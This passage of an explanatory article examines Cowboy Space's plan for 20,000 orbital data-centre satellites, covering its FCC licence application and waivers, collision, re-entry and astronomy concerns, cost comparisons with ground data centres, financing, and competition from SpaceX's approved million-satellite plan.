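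The dawn-dusk orbit makes the timetable tighter because a launch site passes under it only at around six in the morning and six in the evening. The day's launches would bunch into those two periods, which may be why the company wants so many pads at each site.

Manufacturing would have to keep the same pace. The company would need to finish 11 upper stages a day and fill them with 55 racks of processors. It would also need about 4,000 megawatts of solar cells a year. Yaffe's slides mention machinery for making more than 10 megawatts of cells. If that is a yearly figure, it would be enough to start with, equipping about ten satellites a year.

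### The Stampede licence

The company applied to the FCC on 11 May 2026. On 12 June the agency accepted the application for review, which means only that it looked complete enough to consider. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) describes 20,000 satellites in dawn-dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 km and lists seven rules the company wants waived.

The most important waiver concerns deadlines. An operator normally has to launch half of its satellites within six years of getting a licence and the rest within nine, and it posts a bond that it can lose if it misses those deadlines. If the FCC granted the licence in early 2027 without this waiver, Cowboy Space would have to launch 10,000 satellites by early 2033. If it first flew in December 2028, it would have about four years left and would need about 2,500 launches a year.

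Cowboy Space argues that the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies, and that Stampede would hardly use any because lasers would carry nearly all its data. This is a good argument about frequencies, but without a deadline, the company could hold permission for 20,000 satellites for many years, and other operators would have to plan around a fleet that might never exist.

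Amazon has shown how hard the deadlines are to meet. It had to put half of its 3,232 internet satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. In March it had 212 in orbit and had asked for more time, according to Via Satellite (2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said it would fall about 1,000 satellites short. Amazon has far more money than Cowboy Space and didn't have to develop a rocket first.

The FCC may loosen some of these rules for everyone. In a July 2026 draft order, it proposed changing how it compares rival applications and dropping the bond for some kinds of satellite.

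On 28 August the FCC's Space Bureau wrote to Cowboy Space about gaps in its application, including the size of its satellites (SatNews, *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are*, 2026). The company published the dimensions in October, but it is unclear whether it has answered the rest of the letter. The application was still pending at the end of that month. Even if the FCC grants the licence, the company plans to ask for changes to it once it has finished designing the satellite. The rocket needs separate approval from the FAA.

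The Secure World Foundation, which works on keeping space usable, asked the FCC to refuse or postpone all the waivers. Its *Comments on Cowboy Space's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) pointed out that the company had never operated a constellation of any size, and suggested that the FCC approve a small number of satellites first and allow more if they work safely. That would do Cowboy Space little harm in the early years, since the company itself said that Stampede could begin commercial service "with as little as a single satellite in orbit", according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* (2026). A licence for 20,000 is mainly useful for persuading investors that there is no legal barrier to growth.

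### Collisions, re-entry and the night sky

The foundation counts about 16,000 working satellites in low Earth orbit now, so Stampede would more than double the number. The foundation mainly objects that the FCC's safety limits apply to one satellite at a time, even though a small risk per satellite adds up over thousands.

| Limit or example for one satellite | Result for 20,000 satellites |
|---|---|
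| 99% chance of leaving orbit at the end of its life | 200 dead satellites left in orbit |
| Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object | Up to 20 collisions |
| At most a 1 in 100 chance that small debris leaves it out of control | Up to 200 more dead satellites |
| 1 in 10,000 chance that re-entry injures or kills someone | 2 people injured or killed |

The company would launch a new set of 20,000 satellites every five years, so these numbers would keep adding up. They are limits rather than forecasts, and satellites that dodge large objects should have far fewer than 20 collisions. But satellites can't dodge fragments too small to track, and the fleet's solar wings would have a total area of about 49 square kilometres.

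Dead satellites are a particular problem at 700 to 1,000 km, where the air is so thin that they can take decades to centuries to fall. At about 24 tonnes each, 200 of them would weigh 4,800 tonnes, roughly a third as much as everything now in Earth orbit. A collision between two could produce thousands of fragments.

Satellites that do come down create other risks. Replacing 4,000 a year would send about 96,000 tonnes of hardware into the atmosphere, which by most estimates is more than twice the mass of meteoroids and dust that enters each year. Scientists don't yet know what that much vaporised metal would do. Steel also survives re-entry better than aluminium, so more pieces would reach the ground. Operators usually aim heavy spacecraft at an empty stretch of ocean, but that takes a strong push at the right moment. Cowboy Space hasn't said how Big Iron would produce that push after venting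 its main fuel.

Astronomers would notice the fleet most at dusk and dawn, because the satellites would form a ring above the line between day and night. For someone directly under the ring, about 3,000 would be above the horizon at once, just when astronomers search for asteroids close to the Sun. In the middle of the night, few or none would be visible from most places far from the poles. The wings would face the Sun, so people on the dark side of the Earth would mostly see their unlit backs. This should make the satellites fainter than their size suggests, though the steel body and any radiators could still shine. The company has promised to reduce reflections but hasn't given a brightness figure.

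In July 2026 three environmental groups asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centres until it had studied their combined effects. Their petition names four applicants, including Cowboy Space, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Even Outer Space Won't Be Safe From Data Centre Pollution, Experts Warn*. The FCC approved SpaceX's system four months later, so a general pause now looks unlikely.

### Could it match costs on the ground by 2031?

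Cowboy Space says its design could make computing in orbit as cheap as on the ground, and has suggested this could happen around 2031. It hasn't published a calculation that outsiders can check. Whether the design can match costs on the ground depends mainly on the cost of a launch, the satellite's weight per kilowatt, how long the chips last, and the cost of power on the ground.

A one-megawatt set of chips that runs for five years uses 43,800 megawatt-hours. Cooling and other losses on the ground might add a quarter. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $4.4 million. A building with its power and cooling equipment costs around $12 million per megawatt and lasts perhaps 15 years, so five years of use adds $4 million. Powering and housing the chips on the ground would cost about $8.4 million in total. Interest, staff and repairs might bring that to $15 million.

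In orbit, the electricity is free once the hardware is there. If Big Iron has to lift 15 tonnes of equipment for its megawatt, or 15 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost:

| Launch price per kg | Basis | Cost of launching 15 tonnes | Cost per kilowatt per year over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,650 | SpaceX's price in 2022 | $40 million | $8,000 |
| $1,000 | NASA's assumption for Starship | $15 million | $3,000 |
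| $200 | Google's threshold | $3 million | $600 |
| Ground electricity, for comparison | 8 cents per kWh | $4.4 million | $880 |

The 2022 price comes from Contrary Research's *Stoke Space* (2026), which gives it as $1,200 per pound.

Google's 2025 paper on Suncatcher is the best-known favourable analysis. Google calculated that at $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite with the same power per kilogram as SpaceX's Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year. US data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 for the same amount of power. Google expected launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, several years after Cowboy Space's date. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which may exceed the launch cost.

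Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, included the satellites in an online cost calculator and got a much worse result. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that, with his standard assumptions, a gigawatt in orbit would cost $42.4 billion, almost three times as much as on the ground. That is about $42 million per megawatt in orbit, compared with about $15 million on the ground. The ground figure is too low to include the chips, so it is a fair benchmark for everything else that Big Iron has to provide.

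To match it, Cowboy Space would have to build a satellite, launch it and operate it for five years for about $15 million, excluding the chips. In 2020 SpaceX executives said that flying a reused Falcon 9 cost the company between $15 million and $28 million, not counting the satellite. Big Iron is a larger rocket, and its upper stage would carry wings, pumps and radiators that an ordinary stage doesn't need. Mass production could cut the cost a lot, but probably not by 2031, given that Falcon 9 flew only seven times in its first three and a half years.

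Five racks of Nvidia's previous-generation chips would cost roughly $15 million to $20 million, several times as much as the electricity they use, so free power saves only a modest share of the total cost. An operator on the ground can also replace broken chips, or fit faster ones after three years and keep the building. In orbit, if 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, the satellite would lose about 11 per cent of its computing over its life.

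Even if its costs stay higher than those on the ground, the company could still make money from customers who can't get power there. It says large data centres in some places wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Yaffe's slides compare that wait with the "weeks" needed to put chips in a finished upper stage and launch it, but this assumes the rocket, factory and launch site already exist.

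If customers rented all 360 of the satellite's processor packages continuously for five years, at $3 an hour each, the satellite would earn about $47 million. After buying the chips, the company would have roughly $30 million left for the rocket and everything else, which might be enough. But rental prices usually fall as newer chips appear. At an average of $1.50 an hour, only $4 million to $9 million would remain.

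### The money, and Big Iron Express

Chips for 20,000 satellites would cost $300 billion to $400 billion at those prices, and Cowboy Space would have to buy them again every five years. The roughly $365 million it has raised would buy chips for about 20 satellites, but it first has to pay for a rocket, which could easily cost more than it has raised.

Cowboy Space doesn't need all the money at once. One working satellite would bring in some revenue and make it much easier to raise more money. Customers could also buy the chips themselves and pay the company for power and cooling. Or lenders could accept the chips as security, as they do for data centres on the ground, though they would probably charge more because they couldn't repossess chips in orbit.

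The company could also raise money by selling space on the rocket. Through a programme called Big Iron Express, outside customers could fly equipment that needs up to a megawatt of power. Very little equipment apart from AI chips needs close to that much. The International Space Station runs on about a tenth of a megawatt.

Ordinary satellites would be a much larger market, especially with Falcon 9 disappearing. Six launches at about $70 million each, roughly what SpaceX has charged for a Falcon 9, would bring in more than Cowboy Space has raised so far. It is unclear whether Big Iron would release customers' satellites or only carry equipment that stays attached. Satellites to be released would also need room on the rocket, since the company's own equipment fills the upper stage. Yaffe said that government customers "want to see a completed rocket", so the programme is unlikely to pay for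 much of the development.

### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. The FCC approved the plan in November, according to the Associated Press article *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

The FCC would find it hard to reject Cowboy Space's 20,000 satellites for crowding the sky after approving a million from SpaceX, although SpaceX has far more experience of running a large fleet. In *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, Grossman (2026) quotes the American Astronomical Society as "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. The society had already asked the FCC to reject a similar plan from Blue Origin for 51,600 satellites.

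SpaceX's permission is bad news for Cowboy Space in almost every other way. Cowboy Space chose its orbits partly to avoid other large fleets, but the permission covers the same range of altitudes. Each SpaceX satellite, called Starmind, would have about 250 kilowatts of power, a quarter as much as a Big Iron, so SpaceX would lose a quarter as much computing if one failed. SpaceX also already has rockets, launch pads, satellite factories and a network of laser links.

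SpaceX is unlikely to launch close to a million satellites soon. Amazon told the FCC that it would "take centuries", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon LEO Asks FCC to Deny SpaceX's Spaced-Based Data Center Proposal* (2026). Amazon is a competitor, but its estimate is consistent with past launch rates. SpaceX took about seven years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites, and at that pace a million would take 700 years. Starship should allow a much faster pace. Even if SpaceX launched only 2 per cent of the fleet, it would have 20,000 satellites with a quarter of Stampede's total power.

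The two companies also have opposite plans for the upper stage. SpaceX wants to recover and reuse it, so that each launch costs little more than fuel and maintenance, while Cowboy Space wants to leave it in orbit and save the weight of a separate satellite. If Starship's upper stage proves cheap to reuse, the weight saving will be worth much less, because SpaceX will be able to launch the extra weight for very little.

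Cowboy Space may find customers who would rather not buy from SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Other AI companies might hesitate to run their models on a competitor's satellites, even at a lower price. But Blue Origin and Starcloud want those customers too, and neither has to develop a new rocket engine before its first commercial satellite can fly.
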